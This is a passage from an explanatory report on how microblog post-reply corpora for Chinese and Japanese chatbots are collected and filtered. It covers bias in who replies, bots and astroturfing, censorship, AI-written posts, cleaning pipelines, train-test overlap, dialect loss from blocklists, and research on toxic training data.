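Random choice unexpectedly made replies more relevant here, probably because many of the stock replies from beam search did not fit their posts. The replies were still far less varied than human ones. Nucleus sampling leaves out rare words by design, which explains some of the gap, but a gap this large also fits the view that training distorts the probabilities.

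Su and colleagues then added a million forum comments, proverbs and book extracts to the training data. One network generated a post that each text could plausibly answer, and another learned to reply from the resulting pairs. After four rounds, judges found 37% of the replies interesting and 43% relevant. So the network needed both more varied text and a better way of choosing from what it had learned.

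### Repetition in the models of 2025 and 2026

Current language models write long, relevant and detailed answers, but they still lack variety and tend to give much the same answer each time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

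*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that this threshold of 0.8 is too easy to reach. Answers to the same request are bound to resemble one another, and 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also passed it. However, pairs in the original study passed two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. This is an extreme case, because answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried.

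They also pointed out that the 2025 study had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes some and finds that answers from 23 models are more alike than human ones in all 13 languages tested. The difference was statistically significant for 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language.

These studies cover general requests, not replies to microblog posts, and current models also learn from many other sources and are trained further after the first stage. The results therefore don't show that microblog pairs cause the repetition. Jiang and colleagues drew answers at random and still found them much alike, so sampling is no longer enough to prevent repetition. Changing the request works better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more varied, and that even the plain request produced some less common metaphors.

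## Whose replies are in the data: spam, bots and unrepresentative users

A chatbot trained on post-reply pairs imitates the people who wrote the replies. They are rarely a representative sample of the public, or even of the platform's users, because researchers choose which accounts to start from, popular posts attract far more commenters than ordinary ones, and the platform deletes some messages before anyone collects them. Some replies also come from spammers, paid commenters or bots.

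### How the starting accounts select the speakers

The posts in the 2013 Weibo corpus came from 3,200 users, mostly in language technology and related fields. Weibo had more than 500 million registered users at the time, so they made up about one user in 156,000.

It is hard to judge how this choice affected the replies, because anyone on Weibo could comment. But people mostly see posts from accounts they follow, so many of the commenters were probably colleagues and students. The replies to the Hawaii post fit this, since one comes from a lab and another asks about the conference talk. A chatbot trained on such pairs would learn how people who know each other from work tease one another, but would have little chance to learn how retired people or factory workers talk.

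Wang, Ke and colleagues chose people who comment on news as the seed users for LCCC. They regarded these users as "high-quality" because bots seldom engage with daily news. The seed users probably had more varied jobs than the 2013 group. They may also have been more political or argumentative than most people on Weibo, but the researchers did not compare them with other users.

The rule also has a gap, because it screens only the seed users, who wrote the posts. Most of the first replies come from people nobody checked. Screening the people who reply would be more useful for training a chatbot, since the network learns to write replies. PersonalDialog has the same gap.

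Sugiyama and colleagues sampled Japanese Twitter users at random, which avoids the bias of seed users. But they took all of each user's tweets, so someone who tweeted fifty times a day counted fifty times as much as someone who tweeted once a day.

Few corpora include the age, sex, region or politics of the people who replied, although PersonalDialog and the collection by Otsuka and colleagues have some of these details. STC and LCCC contain only text, so nobody can compare their writers with the population. A survey of account holders would not show who replies, because people who reply may differ from people who only read.

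Random samples of users are rare even in political research. Bolsover, in *Slactivist USA and Authoritarian China*, notes that no earlier study of political speech on social media had used one, and analyses more than 1,000 active American Twitter users and Chinese Weibo users from late 2014. Mainland China, where Twitter is blocked, had only about 0.17% of the platform's monthly users, according to Bolsover and Howard (2018) in *Chinese computational propaganda*. A corpus of Chinese-language tweets would therefore come mostly from people who live elsewhere, along with a few who get around the block.

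### Popular posts and prolific accounts

Without a limit on replies per post, a few popular posts can supply most of a corpus. If post $i$ has $k_i$ replies and the researchers keep at most $c$ replies to any post, that post's share of the pairs is

$$\frac{\min(k_i,c)}{\sum_j \min(k_j,c)}$$

The sum in the denominator covers all the posts. In an invented example, a crawl finds 1,000 posts, ten with 500 replies each and the rest with two each.

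| Limit on replies per post | Pairs from the ten popular posts | All pairs | Share from popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 6,980 | 72% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,980 | 34% |
| 30 | 300 | 2,280 | 13% |

The limit on replies per post affects who is speaking as well as the topics. Two replies to an ordinary post probably come from the writer's friends, while most people who reply to a post with 500 replies are probably strangers. A corpus with no limit should therefore contain more replies from fans, hecklers and advertisers. A limit that keeps the earliest replies, as in the 2013 corpus and STC, favours users who reply within minutes, including any bots.

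Prolific accounts can distort a corpus too. Bolsover and Howard collected 1.18 million tweets from early 2017 that used any of 27 hashtags related to China. The tweets came from 254,132 accounts, but the 100 busiest accounts wrote 28% of them. Twitter's data shows which software sent each tweet, and 71 of these 100 accounts posted entirely or almost entirely through known automation services. Eleven accounts wrote nearly 90% of the tweets with the Chinese hashtag for "human rights". They mostly posted articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights over and over.

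This is an extreme case because political groups target such hashtags. The count also covers all tweets, not just replies. Pairing posts with replies would remove many of these tweets, since a bot that only broadcasts slogans and gets no replies contributes no pairs. Bots that write replies are therefore the bigger problem for a dialogue corpus.

Comments on Weibo news were much less concentrated. Bolsover and Howard also gathered 1,543,165 comments on the posts of 26 major news and government accounts. These came from 815,776 users, about 1.9 comments each, and only 145 users wrote 100 or more. It is therefore not safe to assume that a handful of accounts write most of the replies on every platform.

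### Do bots ignore the news?

LCCC's assumption that they do had already failed at least once. In May 2015, about ten Weibo accounts began commenting on a year-old post in which the government information office of Zhenjiang, a city in eastern China, congratulated three students on winning a mathematics contest. The comments demanded severe punishment for lawyers who break the law. One of the students, Pu Zhiqiang, had the same name as a human rights lawyer then in detention.

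Global Voices' *Robot Commenters Accidentally Expose Themselves on China's Weibo Platform* reports that each account posted two or three comments from the same short list, two of which contained the same typing error. The obvious explanation is a program that searched Weibo for the lawyer's name, although nobody found the program. A network trained on the exchange would learn to answer good news about students with a call for a police crackdown.

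A single incident can't show how common such comments are. The study of 26 news and government accounts is better evidence, and it mostly supports the assumption behind LCCC. Bolsover and Howard examined the 145 heaviest commenters and found no sign of automation in their posting patterns, wording or software. They did find trolling, and the busiest commenter spent most of the time attacking other users.

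But this check would have missed the accounts from 2015, which each wrote at most three comments under that post. Bolsover and Howard could also have missed such a thread because they collected comments at least two weeks after each post appeared, and Weibo deleted the 2015 thread about eight days after users noticed it. Earlier research that they cite is less reassuring about fake accounts, which may be run by people. Such accounts had reposted 6% of the news stories in one study, and made up 30% of the opinion leaders.

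Many pro-government commenters are people, and LCCC's rule is not designed to exclude them. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) describes how a blogger released emails from a local propaganda office that contained just over 40,000 comments written for the government. From these, a research team estimated that the government produces nearly 450 million such comments a year. The writers were mostly government employees who posted as part of their jobs, and the team found strong evidence that the comments were not automated.

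That total is small compared with Weibo's traffic, which Wang, Lu and colleagues put at over 100 million messages a day in 2013, or more than 36 billion a year. The 450 million comments would be about 1.2% of those messages if all had appeared on Weibo, but only about a quarter of government-directed posts were Weibo comments, so the share is about 0.3%. This estimate is crude because it applies one local office's habits to the whole country.

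The share of comments written for a government can be far higher under news articles. Miller (2016), in *Automated detection of Chinese Government astroturfers using network and social metadata*, studied 70 million comments on 19 Chinese news websites and estimated that government astroturfers, people who pose as ordinary members of the public, wrote about 15% of them. Miller's classifier, trained on data about when and how people posted, recognised comments from a leaked set with up to 94.1% accuracy. The estimate doesn't cover Weibo, but *Propaganda Among Comments* (2023), a thesis on Weibo posts about Taiwan by state media, also finds government commenters among the trending comments. They differed from ordinary users in wording, comment length and response time, so keeping only the earliest comments would change their share of a corpus.

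By looking for seed users in the comments under news posts, the LCCC researchers may therefore have avoided advertising bots but searched where state commenters gather. We can only guess how much this affected the corpus. Most of the text comes from the seed users' own posts and the comments below them, and propaganda offices have little reason to comment on posts about insomnia or dinner.

### What deletion and censorship remove

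Chinese censors block some messages before they appear and delete others later, although they leave up a good deal of criticism of officials. A crawl can collect only the messages that remain. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 comments on a subject express a certain view, and censors delete 80 of those 100 before the crawl. The corpus then contains 20 comments with that view and 900 without it, so the view's share falls from 10% to 2.2%. This loss happens before the researchers apply their own filters, and no later step can restore the missing comments.

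Deleting a post also removes the replies below it, whichever side the commenters took. When Weibo took down the Zhenjiang thread, both the robots' demands and users' jokes about them were lost. Self-censorship is even harder to detect, because people who expect a message to disappear may never write it, and nobody can measure that loss from the corpus.

Neither Weibo nor Twitter data would teach a network how Chinese speakers talk among themselves about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The Weibo crawl by Wang, Lu and colleagues ran until 5 June 2013 and so included the anniversary, but censorship makes open discussion of the crackdown there almost impossible. A network trained on Weibo would therefore learn next to nothing about it. On Twitter, Bolsover and Howard found that a group of 22 automated accounts commemorating the 1989 protests wrote 10% of all the tweets in their collection. A network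 trained on the hashtags in that collection would learn about the subject mainly from those accounts.

The date of a crawl also matters because Twitter removes some bots itself. Eighteen of the 100 busiest accounts in Bolsover and Howard's data had disappeared by the time they examined the profiles, and those 18 had written more than 5% of the tweets. A team that collected tweets with the same hashtags later would have found fewer bots without filtering any out.

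### How much text on X is AI-written

Language models have made it easy to write replies that look individual. The largest recent count comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. It covers about a million posts that users of Pangram's browser extension came across between April and July 2026 and agreed to share results for. The posts came from five platforms, which did not include Weibo. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* gives the figure for X as 10.0%. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that 9% of items on X with 50 to 250 words were fully AI-generated, compared with 29% of longer ones.

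These figures are weak evidence about ordinary replies, because Pangram left out everything under 50 words. An English post at X's standard 280-character limit has about 50 words, so the count excludes nearly all normal posts and replies. The published results for X also do not separate replies from posts. Pangram did separate them on Reddit, where 98.1% of replies were human-written. That result may not hold for X, because Reddit has its own moderators and rules against spam.

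The sample consists of people who chose to install an AI detector. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argues that the true figure is probably higher, because these people are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. The figure could also be too high if they follow many accounts about AI, whose owners may use AI more.

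Then there is the detector's own error. Pangram estimates that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, got a much worse result from EditLens, an open detector that Pangram helped to develop. They ran it on 109,355 LinkedIn posts written before ChatGPT existed, and it classed 6.56% of them as AI-generated. For posts from 2025 and 2026, the figure was 23.16%. If $f$ is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags and $s$ is the share of AI texts that it correctly flags, then

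$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-f}{s-f}$$

If EditLens caught every AI-generated post, correcting for the human posts it wrongly flagged would lower the AI-generated share on LinkedIn from 23.16% to 17.8%. The same correction would barely change Pangram's 9% for shorter items on X if its error rate is one in 10,000, as the company claims. At EditLens's error rate, the 9% would fall to 2.6%. Pangram used a different, newer model, so there is no reason to think its error rate is that high, but the one-in-10,000 figure is the company's own.

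Detectors also miss AI text, especially from models trained to write like Twitter users. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned several language models on 800 or 2,000 real tweets, at a cost of 3 cents to $26 per model. They then mixed the models' tweets with equal numbers of human ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how often a commercial detector, a classifier trained on that model's output, and human readers were right.

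| Writer of the AI tweets | Commercial detector (GPTZero) | Specially trained classifier | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given a topic | 94.5% | 99.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | 49.4% | 71.6% | 53.9% |

None of the four ready-made detectors scored above 61% on text from any fine-tuned model. The classifier did better only because it was trained on examples from the same model, which a researcher cleaning a corpus would not have. A count based on detectors is therefore more likely to miss AI text from someone who fine-tuned a model than from someone who used one unmodified.

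Grok's replies on X can be identified without an AI-text detector, by user ID, because Grok posts them from its own account when users mention it. *Asking Grok* (2026) describes a random sample of 452,045 of these replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025. The sample does not show what share of all replies on X came from Grok, but it alone is about a tenth the size of STC.

### Chatbots trained on other chatbots' replies

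The dialogue corpora of 2011 to 2022 contain spam and posts by simple bots, but they predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A team that crawled X today would also collect replies written by current language models. Pairing software would readily include Grok's replies, since each is already linked to the message that prompted it.

How a team forms its pairs could make this worse. *@GrokSet* (2026) finds that Grok's replies receive 37.5% fewer direct replies than human tweets in the same conversations, so they are more likely to be the last message on a path through the reply tree. EVA was trained to produce only the last message of each path. In a new corpus built for that method, Grok's replies would make up a larger share of the messages the chatbot learns to produce than of the conversations.

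Researchers can remove Grok and other declared bots, such as Weibo's Comment Robert, by user ID, as long as they do so before stripping out the IDs to protect users' privacy. This doesn't work for text that people generate with a model and post under their own names. AI-written posts might also attract more replies, which would add more pairs to the data. On LinkedIn, Wu, Ng and colleagues found that a post received 1.9% more comments for each rise of 0.1 in its AI score, which runs from 0 to 1. Most of that increase was due to features such as greater length, so the effect may be weaker on a microblog.

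How training on model-written replies affects a chatbot is still mostly conjecture. Current models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, so their replies would probably make the training data less varied than replies written by people. A model could also be trained on its own output. X trains Grok on public posts, and these include Grok's own replies unless X removes them.

The wider web has the same problem. In a July 2026 crawl, Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on 35% of the pages that dated from after ChatGPT's release. It used a version of EditLens, which may have wrongly flagged some of those pages.

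For now, the surest way to avoid AI-written replies is to use old ones. Dawkins and her colleagues took their human tweets from existing datasets and excluded any written after March 2022. A chatbot trained on such a corpus would learn from people and older bots, but not from any slang, events or users that appeared later.

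## Cleaning the corpora, and what the filters miss or wrongly remove

Nobody can read millions of pairs, so researchers use software to remove advertisements, insults, broken text and replies that have nothing to do with the post. Any such filter leaves some bad pairs in the corpus and removes some good ones, and a stricter setting leaves fewer bad pairs but removes more good ones. The filters grew from a few simple rules in 2013 to long pipelines of rules, word lists and trained models by 2020.

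### Rules for length, repetition and script

Wang, Lu and colleagues removed posts of fewer than ten Chinese characters and replies of fewer than five, partly to exclude generic replies such as "wow". They kept only the first 100 replies to each post. To find advertisements, they looked for long replies that appeared more than twice under different posts, and they deleted these even from the separate store of replies for retrieval systems.

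These rules need no labelled data, and anyone can check what they do. But the advertisement rule relies on repetition, so it would probably miss an advertiser who rewords each message. It would also have missed the copied comments about lawyers in Zhenjiang, which all appeared under a single post. And it would delete a proverb or song lyric that several people quoted.

Sugiyama and colleagues at NTT used blunter rules for Japanese tweets. They removed account names and emoji, then dropped retweets, tweets from bots and tweets with links. They also dropped every tweet containing parentheses, because Japanese emoticons such as (^_^) use them, but this removed tweets with ordinary parenthetical remarks too. Finally, they required hiragana and katakana, the two Japanese syllabic scripts, to make up at least 30% of a tweet. This presumably removes foreign text and strings of symbols, but it would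 also remove a Japanese tweet written mostly in Chinese characters, such as a headline or a list of names.

Another NTT rule removed tweets that had a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1 to another tweet from the same day. Tweets of fewer than 20 characters were exempt, because otherwise greetings like "good morning" would almost vanish from the corpus. But the average reply in the finished corpus has only 20.3 characters, so the rule probably skipped a large share of the replies. Sugiyama and colleagues do not report how they recognised bots or how many tweets each rule removed. The filters left 2.1 billion examples, so the corpus was still very large even if they removed a lot of good text.

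### LCCC's rules, blocklists and classifiers

Wang, Ke and colleagues began cleaning LCCC with nine rules. Four of them edit a conversation without discarding it. They delete platform tags such as "Reply to @", delete web addresses, cut conversations of more than 30 messages into shorter ones, and reduce a phrase that someone repeats more than six times in a sentence to a single copy. The other five discard a conversation if the reply

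- is too long or too short;
- looks like an advertisement under the 2013 rule;
- is identical to the post;
- takes one of several stock forms, such as "me too";
- consists almost entirely of very common three-word sequences.

NTT dropped any tweet that contained a link. LCCC removes only the link and keeps the message, so replies that depend on the missing link also stay in the corpus.

The next step used blocklists, which remove a whole conversation if it contains a single listed item. The lists cover swearing, politically or otherwise sensitive words, dialect, people's names, unfamiliar abbreviations, emoji, and words connected with advertisements, pictures or videos. They also cover specialist terms. "You could try levofloxacin" may be a sensible reply to a friend who is ill, but a chatbot that learned it would recommend an antibiotic to strangers. When Wang, Ke and colleagues checked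 the older STC corpus against their lists, 60% of its conversations contained a listed item. Special symbols count as well as swear words, so this is not the share of conversations that were rude.

Word lists cannot catch replies that are simply irrelevant. For example, one person posted about nearly using face wash as toothpaste, and a reply said that green was this year's fashionable colour. For cases like this, the team trained two classifiers based on BERT, a language model for analysing text. They trained the first on 100,000 conversations that people had labelled as noisy or clean. Noise included replies that were irrelevant, ungrammatical, incomplete or tied to a passing event, and replies that named a place, festival, time or gender missing from the post. This classifier labelled 73.76% of its test conversations correctly. They trained the second on 10,000 labelled messages to detect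 posts that depend on outside context, and it was correct 77.60% of the time.

These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test conversations were noisy. If 70% were clean, a program that called everything clean would be 70% accurate. The researchers adjusted how confident a classifier had to be before it removed a conversation, and used a looser setting for LCCC-large.

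### Scoring relevance for EVA2.0

For the first EVA, Zhou and colleagues adopted LCCC's rules and the same categories of blocked words, but describe no classifiers. Gu and colleagues later found that many of the replies in that corpus had little to do with the messages before them. They removed whole datasets that did not suit casual chat, such as customer-service conversations from an online shop, which had taught models to talk like shop assistants. They then gave each remaining conversation a score:

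$$S=0.1\,S_1+0.8\,S_2+0.1\,S_3$$

$S_1$ is higher when the reply shares words with earlier messages. Each shared word adds the square root of its distance, so a word from the previous message adds 1 and a word from four messages back adds 2. $S_2$ is the logarithm of a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is appropriate. $S_3$ measures fluency by how probable the messages are under a simple statistical model of Chinese. The team set a separate threshold for each source and discarded conversations that scored below it.

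The classifier behind $S_2$ matters most. It was trained on LCCC to recognize appropriate replies, so its examples lacked any kind of good reply that LCCC's filters had removed.

Cleaning reduced the corpus from 1.4 billion sessions to 0.4 billion, even though the second figure includes some added sources. Average relevance rose from 55.2 to 93.8. This is weak evidence of quality, because the team selected conversations using much the same scores, so the averages would have risen whatever the scores measured. Fluency, measured by $S_3$, also improved, but $S_3$ does not adjust for length, and the average message shrank from about 26 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 20. Shorter messages have higher probabilities, so some of the apparent gain may come from length alone.

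### How many conversations survive

Wang, Ke and colleagues give enough figures to calculate how much of their Weibo crawl survived.

| | Single exchanges | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 52.7 million | 26.7 million |
| After cleaning (LCCC-base) | 3.35 million | 3.47 million |
| Share that survived | 6.4% | 13.0% |

Overall, 8.6% of conversations survived the filters. Longer conversations survived at twice the rate of two-message ones, which is odd because one listed word removes a whole conversation and longer ones contain more words. If every message had the same independent chance of passing, a 6.4% survival rate for two messages would imply about 0.4% for four. The longer conversations in LCCC-base average 3.9 messages, but they survived at about thirty times that 0.4% rate.

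One possible reason is that the longer conversations were cleaner to begin with. People tend to answer only comments that make sense to them. They seldom answer an advertisement or a row of emoji, so many of these end up as the only reply in a single exchange.

The pipeline may also have been less likely to remove longer conversations. Several rules check "the response", and if that means only the last message, those rules did not check the earlier ones. A classifier may also recognise a relevant reply more easily when it has more text to use. Splitting very long conversations would also have increased the number that remained, though probably not by much.

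Counts for each step would help to separate these explanations, but the paper gives only the totals. The gap is smaller in LCCC-large, which used a looser classifier setting and kept 11.5% of single exchanges and 16.8% of longer conversations. This might mean that the classifiers caused part of the gap, or it might equally reflect the other sources in that version, most of which supplied single exchanges.

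### What a 74% accurate filter does

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pairs are noisy, and that a filter correctly classifies 74% of both the good and the noisy pairs. It discards 222 noisy pairs and leaves 78. It keeps 518 of the 700 good pairs and discards 182. Of the 596 pairs in the cleaned corpus, 13% are noisy, and 45% of the discarded pairs were good.

More generally, if $n$ is the share of noisy pairs at the start and $a$ is the filter's accuracy on each kind, the share of noise afterwards is

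$$\frac{n(1-a)}{n(1-a)+(1-n)\,a}$$

The share of noise left after filtering depends heavily on how noisy the original corpus was. If 60% of the pairs were noisy, the same filter would leave a corpus that was still 35% noise.

The last row of the table assumes a stricter threshold that removes 95% of the noisy pairs but also half of the good ones.

| Filter | Good pairs left | Noisy pairs left | Share of noise |
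|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Right 74% of the time | 518 | 78 | 13% |
| Stricter | 350 | 15 | 4% |

LCCC's pipeline must have been closer to the strict setting. A filter that wrongly keeps 26% of noisy pairs would keep 26% of even a corpus made entirely of noise, but LCCC-base kept only 8.6% of its raw data. The rules, blocklists and second classifier account for some of the difference, and a strict threshold on the first classifier may account for more. When raw data is plentiful, losing half of the good pairs may be acceptable if the lost pairs resemble the ones kept.

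### Does cleaning improve the chatbot?

Testing whether cleaning improves replies would require training the same model on raw and cleaned versions of one corpus. Wang, Ke and colleagues compared models trained on LCCC with models that were not, but they trained none on the raw crawl. Judges gave the top mark, for replies that were fluent, relevant and informative, to 46.7% of replies from a model trained on LCCC-base and 42.4% from a Transformer trained on STC alone. But the first model was also trained on novels and had more layers, so the gain may have nothing to do with cleaning.

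Their test also suited this purpose poorly. They fine-tuned every model on STC and measured how well it predicted replies from STC, where 60% of conversations contained something on their own blocklists. Fine-tuning therefore brought back much of what cleaning had removed, and a model that avoided emoji or slang could score lower for it. The model trained on LCCC-large did slightly better than the LCCC-base model, with 48.6% of its replies getting the top score. But it was also trained on 5.2 million more conversations, so this doesn't show that looser filtering is better.

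Gu and colleagues cite EVA2.0 as evidence that careful cleaning helps. Its smallest version has 300 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the original EVA, and was trained on a third as much data. Yet it scored 16.2 for word overlap with human replies in single exchanges, against 13.1 for EVA. The full-size EVA2.0 scored 17.0, and judges found 76% of its replies sensible, compared with 68% of EVA's.

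However, the two models also used different decoding methods. EVA used nucleus sampling, while EVA2.0 combined sampling with beam search, a bonus for longer replies and a ban on repeated sequences. When Gu and colleagues ran the full-size EVA2.0 with sampling alone, its overlap score fell to 12.2 and judges found only 60% of its replies sensible, both below EVA's figures. The choice of decoding method could therefore account for the whole improvement. The comparison doesn't show that cleaning did harm, because EVA2.0's sampled replies were far more varied than EVA's, which suggests that the sampling settings differed.

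Better evidence comes from film subtitles. Akama, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness*, trained the same type of network on 79 million pairs of consecutive subtitle lines and then on the better half of them. They scored each pair, with $x$ as the first line and $y$ as the second, by adding two measures after dividing each by its average:

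$$S_C=\sum_{(f,e)}\max(\text{nPMI}(f,e),0)\,\frac{|f|}{|x|}\,\frac{|e|}{|y|},\qquad S_R=\max(\cos(v(x),v(y)),0)$$

$S_C$ measures connectivity using phrases $f$ and $e$ that often occur together across a pair, such as "why" and "because". Phrases that make up more of their lines get more weight. nPMI measures how much more often the two phrases occur together than chance would predict. Ritter and colleagues had searched Twitter for similar phrase pairs in 2011. $S_R$ measures relatedness by comparing lists of numbers, $v(x)$ and $v(y)$, that represent what the lines are about.

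People rated the networks' replies to 100 test lines and found 62% acceptable without filtering and 85% with it. The network trained on all the pairs answered "Because we want to keep him safe" with "I don't know what you're talking about", while the one trained on the better half answered "We need to get him out of here". Filtering by entropy, which targets dull pairs rather than unrelated ones, produced at most 75% acceptable replies. In a smaller Japanese test, removing the worst tenth of the pairs raised acceptable replies from 61% to 73%.

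The method also removed many good pairs. Raters gave 77 of 200 randomly sampled pairs a score of at least 4 out of 5, and 27 of those 77 were in the half that the filter would discard. Some had no visible link in wording or topic, but the raters could imagine a situation that connected them. Such replies are common on microblogs. For example, a filter like this might well remove the complaint from people coding in the lab, which makes sense as a reply to the post about a sunset in Hawaii but mentions neither sunsets nor travel.

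The gain on Weibo or Twitter would probably be smaller, because most microblog pairs at least contain a real reply. In subtitle data, two consecutive lines may come from different scenes, and raters found only about half of the original pairs acceptable.

### Duplicates shared by training and test sets

A repeated pair can make a model look better than it is if one copy is in the training set and another in the test set. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, found that 23.15% of the test examples in DailyDialog and 34.49% of those in a version of OpenSubtitles were identical to training examples. Neither corpus comes from a microblog. DailyDialog draws on websites for learners of English, which apparently share teaching material, and OpenSubtitles contains several versions of some films.

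Given "Nice to see you, Patrick", one model replied "Bob! I hear your team won the match". The name Bob could only have come from the same exchange in its training data. On DailyDialog, this model's BLEU score fell from about 34 to about 8 after Wen and colleagues removed near-copies of training examples from the test set. On OpenSubtitles, it fell from 15 to 3. Scores on the original test sets also kept rising as the model trained longer and memorised more, so results from different papers partly reflect how long each team trained. Csaky and colleagues tested their entropy filter mainly on DailyDialog, so their results there may be inflated too.

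Microblog corpora have a related problem. STC contains few exact copies, but each post has about twenty replies. Wang, Ke and colleagues split its post-reply pairs at random and held out fewer than 1% of them for validation and testing, so almost every test post must also appear in the training set with different replies. This makes the test easier than replying to a new post, because the network has already learned what people tend to say under the test post.

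Corpora built from reply trees carry a similar risk, because two paths can share every message except the last. Wen and colleagues avoided such leaks by keeping each conversation or film whole when they divided the data. The equivalent for a microblog is to keep a post and all the replies below it on the same side of the split. Sugiyama and colleagues instead monitored training with tweets from 28 March 2018. This separates most conversations, but not those that continued from the day before.

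### Lost dialects and minority voices

LCCC's blocklists deliberately remove dialect, and its classifier may have removed more by accident. Wang, Ke and colleagues' example of a reply that is "not fluent" answers someone who could not sleep. The writer of the reply had woken from a nightmare after dreaming again about what frightened them most. Apart from one apparently miswritten word, the reply is ordinary Cantonese. One example cannot show how often the people who labelled the 100,000 training conversations marked such replies as noise, but if they often did, the classifier learned to treat a language with tens of millions of speakers as bad Chinese.

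In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in English by examining C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. C4's makers had discarded every page containing a word from a list originally compiled to keep rude words out of search suggestions. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets, then calculated how many pages in each dialect the list had removed.

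| Most likely dialect of the page | Removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Much of the removed text was harmless. In a sample of removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual content, and other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Among the removed pages that Dodge and colleagues read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. They recommend against using blocklists on web text.

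African American English was already rare in C4 before the blocklist was applied. The removal rates imply that it made up about 0.11% of pages then, compared with 0.07% in the final corpus, so the blocklist is not the main reason for its scarcity. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, and C4's list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. A typical tweet is much shorter than a web page, so a blocklist would probably remove a smaller share of tweets, although the difference between dialects could persist.

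Replacing the list with a classifier doesn't necessarily help. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that people who labelled training data often misjudged African American English as offensive. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in the dialect as offensive as other tweets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets. Sap and colleagues suggest prompting labellers to consider a tweet's dialect, or its writer's likely race, before they judge it.

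Filtering pairs makes this bias worse because both messages have to pass. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages in standard English and 20% in African American English. Then 81% of harmless pairs in standard English pass, but only 64% of those in African American English do.

Bias of this kind can also affect the finished model. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods for reducing toxic output from GPT-2, all of which relied on comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words for minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". When the researchers gave the models the first half of a tweet in African American English, all the treated models were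 more likely to change the subject. The study tested changes to a model rather than the removal of training text, but one of its methods, further training on harmless comments only, is close to training on a filtered corpus.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

Filtering out toxic text might also make a model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with about a billion parameters on C4 and text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant, varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%, and then tried to make the trained models less toxic.

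The main method was steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it writes. A language model appears to represent an idea such as toxicity as a direction in those numbers, so steering can push the model the opposite way. If the training data contains few toxic examples, that direction may overlap with those for unrelated ideas, and pushing against it disturbs them too. With more examples, the model may represent toxicity more distinctly. In support of this, simple classifiers that read the internal numbers recognised toxic text slightly better in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on clean data.

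The table compares models trained on data containing no 4chan text with models trained on data containing 10% 4chan text. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of their output on two sets of prompts, from 0 to 100. The last column gives the models' error in predicting ordinary web text. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| 4chan text | Correction | Toxicity, first set | Toxicity, second set | Prediction error |
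|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| None | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| None | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| None | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before any correction, the model trained with some 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model, and its prediction error was almost the same. Preference training gave a similar result, so the benefit doesn't depend on steering alone. The benefit was much smaller with fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers. On the first set of prompts, the score was 37.6 with 10% 4chan text and 39.3 with none.

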